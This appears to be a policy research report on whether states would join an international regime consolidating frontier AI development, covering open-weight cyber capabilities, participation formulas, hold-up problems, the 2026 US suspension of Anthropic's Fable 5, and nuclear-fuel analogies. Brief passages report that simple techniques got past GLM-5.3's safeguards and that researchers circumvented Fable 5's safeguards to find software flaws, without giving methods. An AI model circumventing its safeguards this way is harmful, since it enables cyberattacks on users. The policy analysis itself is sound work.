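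Cyber defence is different because the defender has to stay ahead of attackers, who can download the same open models. Britain's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that the best open models had the hacking ability of closed ones released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for GLM-5.3, a newer Chinese model, is 6 to 7 months, as Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Defenders with frontier access can use those months to find and fix weaknesses, but a state that relies on open models gets its tools at the same time as attackers.

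In a controlled test described by Bogaart and colleagues, the open model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing models, but AISI also found that safeguards barely impeded its tests of other open models. Some developers are more careful. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot deliberately weakened that model's ability to write attacks before releasing it. This helps everyone's security, but it also makes the best open model less useful to a government's own security testers.

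Open models aren't entirely free of foreign control either. Kimi K3.1 Pro comes with its own licence and has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips. That is more than the 16-chip limit in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, which would apply to non-members too, so a state could run the model only in a monitored facility.

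The supply of new open models also depends on competition between developers, which a consolidation regime is meant to end. The US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla, but most of the leading open models are Chinese. If China joined a regime that barred its companies from frontier training, states could keep the models they had already downloaded but would get no better ones, and those models would fall further behind as the joint project made progress. Open weights therefore give a state a good reason to refuse while few others have joined, but a weaker one as the regime approaches full membership. They matter most to states that would never train a frontier model anyway and so give up little by joining.

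### Cost, coordination and counter-offers

A partnership that wants more than open weights needs a great deal of money. Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, much of it for AI. The EU's gigafactory plan totals about €30 billion over several years, roughly 5 percent of the American figure, and private investors have to provide two-thirds of it. The first sites should open around mid-2028, a year later than Abecassis and colleagues assumed. Even a programme limited to industrial AI would cost several hundred billion dollars, by Brookings' estimate, while existing European and national funds could provide tens of billions.

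Abecassis and colleagues reply that the partners need not match American spending, because DeepSeek and Mistral came close to the frontier for much less. This only weakly supports their plan, because both companies followed the leaders at a distance. In the same memo, they reject that approach as inadequate, partly because a follower has to keep spending without ever earning the leader's profits.

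Governments also find it easier to raise money than to spend it jointly. European governments compete over who will host the data centres and whose company will lead. Gaia-X, a European project to build a shared cloud, produced standards and pilot schemes but no serious competitor to American companies. Brookings contrasts it with Airbus, which had its own balance sheet, responsibility for delivering aircraft and binding orders from customers. Brookings recommends starting with a few governments and companies and one funded product. Companies can pool resources more quickly than governments. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha had formed a partnership, though this is far smaller than a joint frontier programme.

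Washington could break up a coalition by making better offers to individual members, and the countries with the most to contribute would probably receive the best ones. The Emirates' deal shows what a country with money and energy can get by negotiating alone. Each departure would make the project more expensive for those who stay. If three of ten equal partners left a $20.6 billion cluster, each remaining partner's share would rise from $2.1 billion to $2.9 billion, making the next American offer more attractive.

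The United States can threaten as well. The EU and more than 20 countries, including Japan and South Korea, have signed its Pax Silica declaration on AI supply chains. Brookings cites a Reuters report on a draft State Department letter that would forbid signatories to join "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent. It seems to be aimed at a Chinese-led organisation, but its wording could also cover a middle-power partnership. Washington could also restrict chips. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, and the European sites would need American chips too. Renting computing power from abroad is no safer than buying chips. According to The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026), the House of Representatives passed a bill in January that would let the Commerce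 Department license remote access to American computing hardware. An independent programme would therefore need American permission, at least until its members could make their own advanced chips.

### Another developer at the frontier

A partnership that overcame all this would add a frontier developer to a world that may already have too many. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing increases the risk of catastrophe and makes safety research less likely to succeed. They also doubt that the winner of a race could completely dominate the losers. If they are right, a country that stayed out of the race would be in less danger than the memo's account of weakness suggests.

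In their memo, Abecassis and colleagues expect their project to be safer than a private company because it would have no duty to make short-term profits, and they think it might push competitors to be more careful. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, who both worked on the memo, concede that a partnership would not put safety first by default. Its members would be paying for it to catch up, and Abecassis and colleagues hope it might "even surpass" the frontier, so its managers would feel some of the same pressure as OpenAI's.

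The harm from one more developer depends on how many there already are. In Gan's illustrative model, the probability of catastrophe rises steeply when a third company joins two, but hardly at all when a fifth joins four. A middle-power project might add little danger in today's crowded field, but it would do much more damage to a regime that had already reduced the field to one or two developers.

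Another danger of such a regime is that a successful global project could become powerful compared with any single signatory, as *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* acknowledges. The bridge powers fear this. They might use their own programme to bargain for real votes in the joint project, and then close it. But their threat to build would be believable only after they had spent billions on the programme, and by then researchers, suppliers and host regions would all have reasons to keep it going.

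## Whether the benefits can outweigh an independent programme

A government considering joining has to weigh the risk that the regime will break its promises against the risk that the country's own programme will never reach the frontier. A short formula compares the two and gives the lowest level of trust in the regime at which joining is the better choice.

### The participation condition

Let q be the probability that the regime keeps its promise. If it does, the member receives benefits worth B. If it doesn't, the member loses D, because it has given up its own programme and come to depend on models it can no longer use. Inspections and lost autonomy cost C either way. Joining is therefore worth

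qB − (1 − q)D − C.

A state that stays out pays K for a programme with a probability p of reaching the frontier. Success is worth W. Falling behind is worth N, which can be positive because the state can still use older or open-weight models. Staying out is therefore worth

V = pW + (1 − p)N − K.

The participation condition requires joining to be worth at least V. Collecting the terms in q gives q(B + D) ≥ V + C + D, so the lowest acceptable q is

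q* = (V + C + D) ÷ (B + D).

If V is larger than B − C, q* is above 1, and the state would refuse even a promise it trusted completely.

The numbers in this example are invented and have no units. All three states receive the same offer, with B = 60, D = 40 and C = 5, and each has N = 10 and K = 10.

| State | p | W | Value of staying out (V) | Lowest acceptable q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak state | 0.05 | 100 | 4.5 | about 0.50 |
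| Rival | 0.5 | 100 | 45 | 0.90 |
| Ambitious rival | 0.5 | 150 | 70 | 1.15 |

The weak state's programme is so unlikely to succeed that the state would give it up for a promise with an even chance of holding. Staying out and building nothing would be better still, because it is worth N, or 10, which raises the lowest acceptable q to 0.55. With these numbers, a programme is worth its cost only if p is above 11 percent (10 ÷ 90). Most outside states are probably below any such threshold, so their real alternative to joining is to go without a programme.

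The rival has an even chance of reaching the frontier, so it must be 90 percent sure that the promise will be kept before it joins. The ambitious rival also values success more highly, perhaps because it expects military superiority, and even a certain promise of these benefits would not persuade it. The regime would have to raise B above 75 if the ambitious rival were certain that the promise would be kept, and to about 88 if it were 90 percent sure.

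Reducing D helps mainly with weak states. If a member could keep a fallback that halved its loss from a cut-off to 20, the required q would fall from 0.55 to 0.44 for the weak state but only from 0.90 to 0.88 for the rival, because the rival would give up a valuable programme whether or not the regime cut it off. Penalties for staying out reduce N instead.

K should include only money the state has yet to spend. If the rival had already spent 8 of the 10, staying out would be worth 53 and it would need a q of 0.98. An offer made before a country builds its data centres can therefore be much smaller than one made afterwards.

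The formula is only a rough guide. It treats a certain gain of 10 as equal to an even chance of 20, but a cautious government would want more certainty about anything its hospitals or armed forces rely on. Governments also know little about p. B is hard to define for a joint project because the members have to agree on what the AI is for. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), an early paper on jointly owned AI, notes that two nations that cannot agree on this may prefer to build separate systems.

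### Sharing knowledge to prevent a race

The participation condition covers whether an outside state would accept a given offer, but the leader also has to find the offer worth making. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models both decisions in a race between two states. It is a preliminary draft, but it is the closest formal study of the nuclear-style bargain applied to AI.

In each period, either state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery. Ordinary discoveries bring immediate benefits, especially if only one state has them. Any discovery at the frontier might also be transformative AI, a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation. In every later period, the first state to reach it gains and the other loses. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both states.

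Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older discovery, which keeps the gap constant. The leader doesn't share the final step to transformative AI. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, the deal ends permanently and each side does whatever it would have done without one. The leader is guaranteed to win, and the laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents, because only the leader experiments and the laggard receives designs that the leader has already tested.

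Whether both sides accept depends on the size of the gap and on how profitable ordinary discoveries are:

- If ordinary discoveries bring small benefits, a laggard that is far enough behind stays out of the race, sometimes without any deal. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect.
- If the benefits are moderate and transformative AI matters a great deal, the gap may have to be neither too small nor too large, which they call the Goldilocks effect. In one numerical example, the deal works when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it prefers to race because it might win. If it is three or more behind, the leader prefers to keep its discoveries because it will probably win anyway.
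- If the benefits are very large compared with the cost of accidents, the states race whatever the gap.

Higher stakes can make agreement easier. When Stafford and Trager cut the loss from coming second to a quarter in the same example, the laggard became willing to stop at any gap, but there was no gap at which the leader still found it worthwhile to share. A leader shares partly because it fears losing. This puts weak states at a disadvantage, because their participation condition is easy to satisfy but their threat to race does not worry the leader. In the model, their best hope is that accidents would do great harm, since the leader may then share even with a distant laggard to stop it from experimenting.

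Sharing knowledge can sometimes persuade the laggard to stop its research when payments cannot. If the leader pays the laggard to stop, the gap between them widens with every discovery the leader makes. Eventually the laggard is too far behind to race, and the leader can stop paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it would resume research shortly before that point. The leader can foresee that too, so it would stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier point, so the deal fails from the start. This happens when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably far off. When discoveries are slow, payments can last long enough to be worth accepting, and in some cases only payments work.

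Stafford and Trager also mention compensating the laggard by letting it use the technology over the internet without learning how it works. They don't model this, but assured access seems to have the same weakness as cash, since the laggard's own ability to build falls behind while it relies on the leader. Sharing knowledge keeps D low, because if the leader cheats, the laggard can return to the race from roughly where it left. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) applies a related test to AI agreements in general, under which the most stable agreement is the one that gives the first state to break it the smallest increase in its chance of winning.

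Perfect inspection is not always necessary. In one extension of the model, the laggard can do research in secret, and when this would be worthwhile for the laggard, the leader refuses to share in the first place. But if transformative AI is far off, or accidents are likely or very harmful, secret research isn't worthwhile. In another extension, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader can share on a fixed schedule instead of after each discovery. However, an honest leader that has had bad luck may have nothing to share when a transfer is due, and the deal then collapses.

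Stafford and Trager see the same pattern in the negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, Washington and Moscow had agreed on a ban on transferring nuclear weapons. The objectors included several countries that American intelligence had judged able to build a bomb within a decade. From late 1967, the superpowers added the promises of civilian technology. These countries were close enough to a bomb to worry the superpowers but far enough behind to accept a deal. The case fits the model, but so would cases in which other inducements mattered more. Some of the same countries were also under an ally's nuclear protection, which the model leaves out.

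### Free-riding and the price of inspection

When many countries are involved, staying out can become more attractive as others join, which means N in the formula rises with membership. A state that remains outside an environmental treaty still breathes the cleaner air, and a state outside an AI regime would still benefit if fewer developers meant less danger. Economists who model environmental treaties look for a stable coalition, one that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) reviews their results. Without additional incentives, such coalitions typically have two or three members, and in one common version of the model they never have more than four, regardless of the number of countries.

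A climate agreement with two or three members would achieve little, but an AI agreement of that size could include every country with a leading AI developer. Such a small membership would be a bigger problem later, when more countries can afford to train dangerous models and the regime needs more members. To attract them, drafters offer benefits that only members receive, since countries get the safety whether or not they join.

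Inspection is part of C, and its cost can rise over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, either of which can refuse to take part. In an invented example, each country gets 1.0 from a race and 2.5 from a pause, before inspection costs. Lower catastrophe risk accounts for 0.9 of the difference and saved development costs for the other 0.6; neither country gives the other any benefits. Each country can therefore spend up to 1.5 on inspection before the agreement stops being worthwhile.

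In this example, enough inspection to deter cheating costs each country about 0.86 at the start of the pause. As both countries add chips, a secret programme could catch up faster, so inspectors have to find it sooner. By month 24 the cost is about 1.80, and both countries would rather race. Cooperation is sustainable only until month 18.9. Halving the price of inspection extends cooperation to month 31.8, and doubling the price prevents it altogether.

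Inspection costs more when the follower is nearly as strong as the leader. Gan estimates that a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying and there is less to copy as it gets closer. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much inspection, at a cost of about 2.35, which is more than the total gain from cooperating. A strong rival may therefore have both a high p and a high C, and the benefits would have to outweigh both.

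### When the leader gains more

The analysis so far assumes that a state cares only about its own gains. A rival may also care how much the leader gains, since the leader could turn its new wealth into military power and use it against the rival. International relations scholars call this a concern for relative gains.

In the invented example, the rival would get 55 from a promise it trusted completely and 45 from staying out, so it would gain 10 by joining. Suppose the leader would gain 40 because it would no longer have to worry about a competitor. If the rival counts each point of the leader's gain as half a point lost to itself, the deal is worth 10 − 20, or −10, and it refuses even though joining would make it richer. In the formula, the extra 20 works like an addition to C and raises the lowest acceptable q from 0.90 to 1.10. The rival would accept a fully trusted promise only if it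 counted each point of the leader's gain as a loss of no more than a quarter of a point.

A larger B may not persuade a rival that is concerned about the leader's gains if the benefits come from trade. Suppose the regime sells the rival more access to its models, which is worth 10 to the rival and earns the leader 20. If the rival subtracts half of the leader's gain from its own, it is no better off. A transfer of 10 from the leader's profits would be worth 15 to the rival, because it also makes the leader poorer. But a leader with the same concern would count the transfer as a loss of 15. If each side subtracted all of the other's gain from its own, no deal could please both.

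Whether a state accepts an offer therefore depends as much on its hostility as on the offer's size. The Netherlands and South Korea have little reason to mind if the United States becomes richer, so ordinary benefits could persuade them to join. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up, provided that competitors are only moderately hostile or the laggard isn't very capable. The danger comes from a capable laggard that sees the leader as an enemy. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) goes further, arguing that no realistic commitment between states can change the relative payoffs when a state believes its survival is at stake.

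However, competition can sometimes make restraint easier. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two AI companies whose profits rise with their own capabilities and fall with their competitor's, and suggest that the results might also apply to the United States and China. If the danger is constant once capabilities outrun safety, then the more each company is harmed by the other's progress, the less danger is needed to sustain joint restraint. This is because when each side's progress mostly cancels out the other's, both lose little by slowing down together. That reasoning applies to a mutual slowdown, and doesn't give a rival a reason to stop while the leader carries on.

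### Belief in a shared catastrophe

W, the value of reaching the frontier, depends on what a government expects to happen when it gets there. Suppose the ambitious rival comes to believe that its own success would bring a 15 percent chance of a disaster in which it loses the prize and a further 100. W falls from 150 to 112.5 (0.85 × 150 − 0.15 × 100), and the lowest acceptable q falls from 1.15 to 0.96. To reduce q by the same amount through benefits alone, the regime would have to raise B by about a third, from 60 to 79.5.

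The 15 percent comes from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), who use it as the risk a state takes by racing to superintelligence. They calculate how bad losing control must look before a state prefers to pause. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about what it takes to win, their formulas imply that each state will match the other's pause if it considers disaster at least about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. It will pause while the other keeps racing only if it considers disaster at least about 8.9 times as bad as a safe victory is good.

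Between those thresholds, both states would rather pause together than race, but neither will pause alone. Fudenberg and Koh find a similar middle range, in which joint racing and joint restraint are both stable. In one of their examples, a company that slows down while its competitor keeps racing ends up less than 2 percent worse off than if it had raced, but that loss is enough to keep it from slowing down. These states need assurance that the other will pause more than they need payment. Inspection helps, since Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities for longer.

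Benefits still matter in the calculation by Roussel and colleagues. If the loser of a safe race keeps 30 percent of the value of winning instead of nothing, the threshold for pausing together falls from about 1.6 to 0.8. Sharing the gains lowers the threshold by making it less frightening to come second.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of disaster may not slow a race. A state deciding whether to deploy AGI first compares this with letting its rival deploy. A disaster would destroy both states whichever one deployed, so the expected loss is the same either way and cancels out. Only the prize for deploying first affects the decision, so the state deploys even when it expects a net loss. Tan observes that the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 as researchers were warning of extinction. This fits the argument, but it also fits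 the simpler explanation that neither government believed the warnings.

The cancellation assumes that the rival will deploy anyway, with the same chance of disaster. A consolidation regime is supposed to reduce that chance. The table below shows the lowest acceptable q when the rival is ambitious and a race carries a 15 percent risk of disaster whoever wins. It compares a regime that is just as dangerous with one that reduces the risk to 5 percent. The numbers are again invented.

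| Cost of disaster to the rival | Regime as risky as the race (15%) | Safer regime (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.14 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 1.14 | 0.01 |

As Tan's argument implies, the size of the disaster matters only if the regime is safer than the race. Otherwise the rival still refuses. If the regime is safer and the disaster is bad enough, the rival would join for almost no benefits and on the weakest promises. No realistic increase in B could have as large an effect. Safety also requires no transfers from the leader, and a rival can value it even if it expects the leader to break its other promises. The concern for relative gains weakens the effect, though, because a rival that gives the leader's losses half the weight of its own would count a disaster in which each lost 1,000 as a loss of only 500.

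A leader that wants to persuade a rival to join on safety grounds has to show that its own project would be safer than a race. Removing competitors is not enough if the remaining developer keeps developing AI at full speed. A weak state has less reason to join for the sake of safety, since its decision hardly changes the risk.

For cases where fear of disaster isn't enough to prevent a race, Tan calculates what share of the prize the loser would need. If x is the expected loss from disaster and I is the cost of deployment, that share must be at least x ÷ (I + 2x). With invented values of x = 20 and I = 10, the minimum is 40 percent, and it approaches half as the expected loss grows. Forethought's plan would sell all later members together at most 23 percent of its joint project. On Tan's assumptions, even a rival that bought the full 23 percent would still have reason to race.

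Fear of an AI disaster can also lead a government to race instead of joining. Tan describes a "saviour premium", the extra reason to race that comes from believing one's own AI would be safer than a rival's. Suppose a government thinks its own system has a 90 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has 80 percent. If a disaster would mean a loss of 1,000, that difference adds 100 to the value of getting there first, and the premium grows with the loss the government fears. The governments that worry most about catastrophe are therefore good candidates for membership only if they trust the regime's engineers at least as much as their own.

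## Whether a promise of access would be kept

The formula for joining treats q, the chance that the regime keeps its promise, as a given number, but in practice q depends on what the supplier will want after the deal. Before a state joins, the supplier needs the state's restraint and offers access in return. Once the state has closed its programme, the supplier has most of what it wanted. By then the state's best engineers have found other work and its ministries run on the supplier's models, so the supplier could raise prices, add conditions or end the service. Economists call this a hold-up problem. To solve it, the supplier has to make a credible commitment, which is a promise others can expect it to keep even when it is tempted to break it.

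A supplier has more reason to keep a promise of access if the member could quickly rebuild its own programme. Suppose, with invented numbers, that breaking the promise would gain the supplier 10 at once, but the member would then restart its programme, reach the frontier T years later, and from then on cause the supplier a loss of 4 a year. If the supplier gives each year's loss 80 percent of the weight of the year before, the total weighted loss is 20 × 0.8^T. If the member needs two years, the loss is 12.8, so the supplier does better to keep its promise. At three years the loss is 10.2, which is barely enough to deter the supplier. At four years it is 8.2, and at ten only 2.1. T tends to rise while a programme stands idle, because the frontier moves on and people leave, so the supplier may have enough reason to keep its promise in the first year but not in the fifth. The supplier also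 has a reputation to protect, but this matters less under a consolidation regime than in an open market, since the other members have few alternatives.

A government can also cut off another state's access without meaning to exploit that state. The government might need the computing power at home during a crisis, or decide that a model is too dangerous to leave in use. A company's promise doesn't bind its government, and a president's promise may not bind the next president. America's allies ran into some of these problems in 2026.

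### From the June directive to the October reversal

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had heavy safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of cyber defenders. On 12 June, the company received an export control directive from the US Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive required it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

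The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing the problem down, but foreign governments could not settle the matter. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes European leaders at the G7 summit as trying to join a conversation between Anthropic and the White House.

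The cut-off was also uneven. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept an older preview version of Mythos. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost its access.

At the summit's opening dinner in Évian, several delegations asked American officials, mainly Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, about exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026), in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*, cited a diplomat who said these partners could be countries or companies. The talks at the summit were inconclusive.

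The first trusted partners were American. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter quoted in Fortune (2026). More than 100 US companies and institutions regained or received access, according to Reuters' *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). OpenAI said the same day that it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Foreign governments had little bargaining power. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) pointed out that the EU signed the Pax Silica declaration in late June, while Washington was still restricting EU access to frontier models.

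Washington lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. The company had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also promised the US government earlier access to important new models, quick warnings about misuse, and computing power for joint research. Lutnick said the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). None of these commitments protects foreign users against another order. The international partners in Project Glasswing were still waiting for Mythos 5.

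The issue still concerned the allies at the NATO summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, described European governments as frustrated by Washington's changes of course, but expected the official agenda to barely mention them. The White House took control of access that month, reportedly including the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, linked this control to a government programme called Gold Eagle.

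In August the administration completed its unpublished framework, which included a 30-day government review before a model's release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that nobody outside the process knew whether a foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner. The G7 delegates had discussed an exemption for allies, but by August "trusted partner" referred to a list that Washington controlled, and allies had no published way to get onto it.

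Even Britain lost pre-release access for a time, although its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5 before its release. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the institute first. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had examined them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that Washington wanted to secure American systems first and that the policy applied to every new frontier model.

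On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn the request, so American developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain therefore regained its access within weeks, but on the same informal basis as before. Anthropic has since offered a newer model to vetted cyber defenders and life scientists through its trusted access programmes, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

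Washington did not break a treaty, because its allies had no treaty that guaranteed access. The episode is better evidence of how quickly a government will act when nothing binds it than of how it would treat a formal promise. Still, the interruption was very long by commercial standards. A cloud contract with guaranteed availability of 99.9 percent allows less than nine hours of downtime a year, and the interruption lasted 18 days, or 432 hours, which is about 49 years of allowed downtime.

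Foreign users of Fable 5 may have been lucky that Anthropic could not tell them apart from Americans, because American customers lost the service too and had the same reason to press for its return. A company that had verified everyone's nationality could obey the next order by cutting off only foreigners. A regime could guard against this by requiring any suspension to apply equally to the supplying country's own citizens, much as trade treaties require governments to treat imported goods like domestic ones. Unlike a promise of unconditional access, this rule would still let the regime withdraw a dangerous model.

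### Eurodif and the fuel bank in Kazakhstan

Countries that import nuclear fuel have faced the risk of broken supply promises since the 1970s. France, Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden set up Eurodif in 1973 to enrich uranium at Tricastin in southern France. Sweden soon withdrew, and in 1975 Iran took over its 10 percent stake through a joint company with France. The shah's government also lent about $1 billion towards the plant and expected to buy a tenth of its output.

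After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new rulers cancelled most of the nuclear programme and stopped paying. They later changed their minds and asked for both the uranium and repayment of the loan. France refused to deliver the uranium, and the dispute lasted until the end of 1991. Under the settlement, France's repayments came to about $1.6 billion in total, and Iran kept its indirect stake. The plant ran from 1979 to 2012 and never supplied Iran with enriched uranium.

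Iranian officials have cited Eurodif ever since as a reason to enrich uranium at home. The case is less clear than they suggest, because Iran abandoned the contract first, but it is a useful warning for a government considering buying into a joint AI project. Iran held shares, had made a large loan and had a legal claim, and through these it eventually got money but no fuel. If Iran had closed a working enrichment programme of its own in exchange for the stake, the money would have been poor compensation.

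The IAEA tried to make fuel supply less dependent on politics by creating a reserve that no single supplier owns. Its fuel bank in eastern Kazakhstan can hold 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to run one large power reactor for about three years. The agency raised $150 million to set up the bank and operate it for 20 years. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, gave $50 million, the United States about $49 million and the European Union up to €25 million. Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates, Norway and Kazakhstan gave the rest. The storage site opened in 2017 and received its uranium in late 2019.

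A country can buy from the bank if it meets three conditions:

- It has lost its supply in exceptional circumstances and cannot replace it on the market or from another government.
- It has a safeguards agreement in force that covers all its peaceful nuclear activities.
- The agency has found no diversion of its declared nuclear material, and the agency's board is not considering any problem with its safeguards.

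The buyer pays the market price in advance, so the agency can replace what it sells. No country is known to have used the bank. This may mean that the market works well, or that a visible reserve discourages suppliers from cutting anyone off. The bank's record is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

The agency's board approved the bank in December 2010 by 28 votes to none, but six countries abstained, including Argentina, Brazil and South Africa. Many developing countries feared that supplier states would use such schemes to take away their right to enrich uranium. The final rules leave that right intact. This made the bank acceptable to more countries, but it also means that a country can use the bank and still build its own enrichment plant.

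Other doubts were harder to remove. The bank supplies uranium hexafluoride, which a factory still has to turn into fuel rods, so a hostile government could put pressure on the factory instead. Kazakhstan has no ocean port, so the agency had to negotiate transit agreements with Russia and China. The condition about the board also leaves access open to political influence, since governments sit on the board and decide which safeguards problems to take up. Iran, whose complaint about supply is the most famous, could not have met that condition during the long dispute over its nuclear programme.

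An AI regime could copy the bank by having an international body store a recent frontier model and reserve enough computing power to run it. A member that lost access could use the stored model if inspectors had confirmed that the member was complying. The stored model would fall behind within months, so the leader would have to keep depositing new ones, and the leader could stop long before it openly cut anyone off. The reserve would then give members some time to find an alternative, but it would not replace frontier access.

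### Devices that could bind a supplier

Researchers and governments have suggested several ways to make a supplier keep its promise, or at least to penalize it for breaking one. Some of these measures already exist, though nobody designed them to enforce a promise of restraint.

| Device | Betrayal it guards against | What it leaves open | In use today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill switches that several members hold | The leader shuts members out, or uses the AI against them, while continuing to run it | Hidden copies, and mistaken or coerced use of a switch | No known case |
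| Model weights divided among members | One member runs, changes or withholds the model alone | Copying while the model runs, and the leader's next model | No known case for a frontier model |
| Data centres abroad | The supplier diverts computing power to its customers at home | Orders against foreign users, and refusal to send new models | Yes |
| Stockpiled chips | A government blocks new hardware | The state may have no good model to run on them | Proposed; no known national reserve |
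| Contracts enforceable in court | The company raises prices or neglects the service | Government orders, and years of delay | Yes |
| Mutual dependence in the chip supply chain | A deliberate, lasting cut-off of a supplier state | Short cut-offs, and states with nothing to withhold | Yes |

A member that lost access could use a kill switch, such as those Forethought would give founding members, only to threaten to take the AI away from the leader too, not to restore its own access. The threat is believable if the member would rather have nobody use the AI than let the leader use it alone. This might be true of a state that expected an attack, but not of one that had only lost a discount.

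The regime also has to decide how many members must agree before a switch works. Suppose that nine founders each have a 2 percent chance per year of using theirs wrongly, because of an error, a coup or blackmail. If any one of them can shut the project down, the chance of a wrongful shutdown is about 17 percent a year (1 − 0.98^9). Requiring two founders to agree reduces that chance to about 1.3 percent, if their mistakes are independent. But a founder that the leader had betrayed would then need an ally to shut the project down, and the leader could try to keep the other founders happy while it mistreated one.

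Dividing control of a model's weights can protect access as well as restrain the leader. Since 1979, cryptographers have known how to split a secret key among several holders so that a set number of them can rebuild it and any smaller group learns nothing. The internet's naming system protects a backup of its master key this way, and any five of the seven holders are enough. An AI project could encrypt a model's weights and split the key among nine founders, with six needed to open it. Any four could then prevent the model's use. The other founders could also decrypt and run the model without the United States, even if two of them refused, as long as they had the encrypted file and enough chips.

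Divided weights are most vulnerable when the model is in use, because the computers that run it need the unlocked weights and whoever controls those computers might copy them. Secure hardware and inspectors could make copying harder. Dividing the weights does much less to protect members' access to the model's successor, since the leader could leave the old model locked up and train a better one in secret. Only limits on the leader's training could prevent that.

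A data centre in the member's territory gives the member some leverage, since the supplier would lose expensive equipment if it withdrew. It would have helped little in June 2026, though, because the American directive applied to people by nationality, wherever they were. A company serving Fable 5 from Frankfurt would still have had to cut off its German users. The host government could seize the building, but it would also need a usable copy of the model and people who could keep it running. The agreement could give the host the right to a local copy if the supplier withdrew.

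Brookings suggests that middle powers jointly buy advanced AI chips and stockpile them. Most rich oil importers already hold similar reserves of oil, worth at least 90 days of net imports. After an embargo began, a member could use its stockpiled chips for several years to run an open model or a model it already had a copy of. The chips would be much less useful for getting back to the frontier, because other countries would keep adding more. If the world's AI computing capacity kept doubling every nine months, a stockpile equal to 1 percent of it would equal only about 0.06 percent after three years, too small a share for the member to catch up.

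Contracts deal best with ordinary commercial problems. A buyer can sue a company that doubles its price or gives the reserved capacity to someone else. But if a government orders the company to cut off access, the contract normally excuses it from doing what the law forbids. Microsoft has promised to fight such an order in court, a promise RUSI describes as an attempt to reassure Brussels, but a judge might rule against Microsoft or rule only after hospitals have lost the service.

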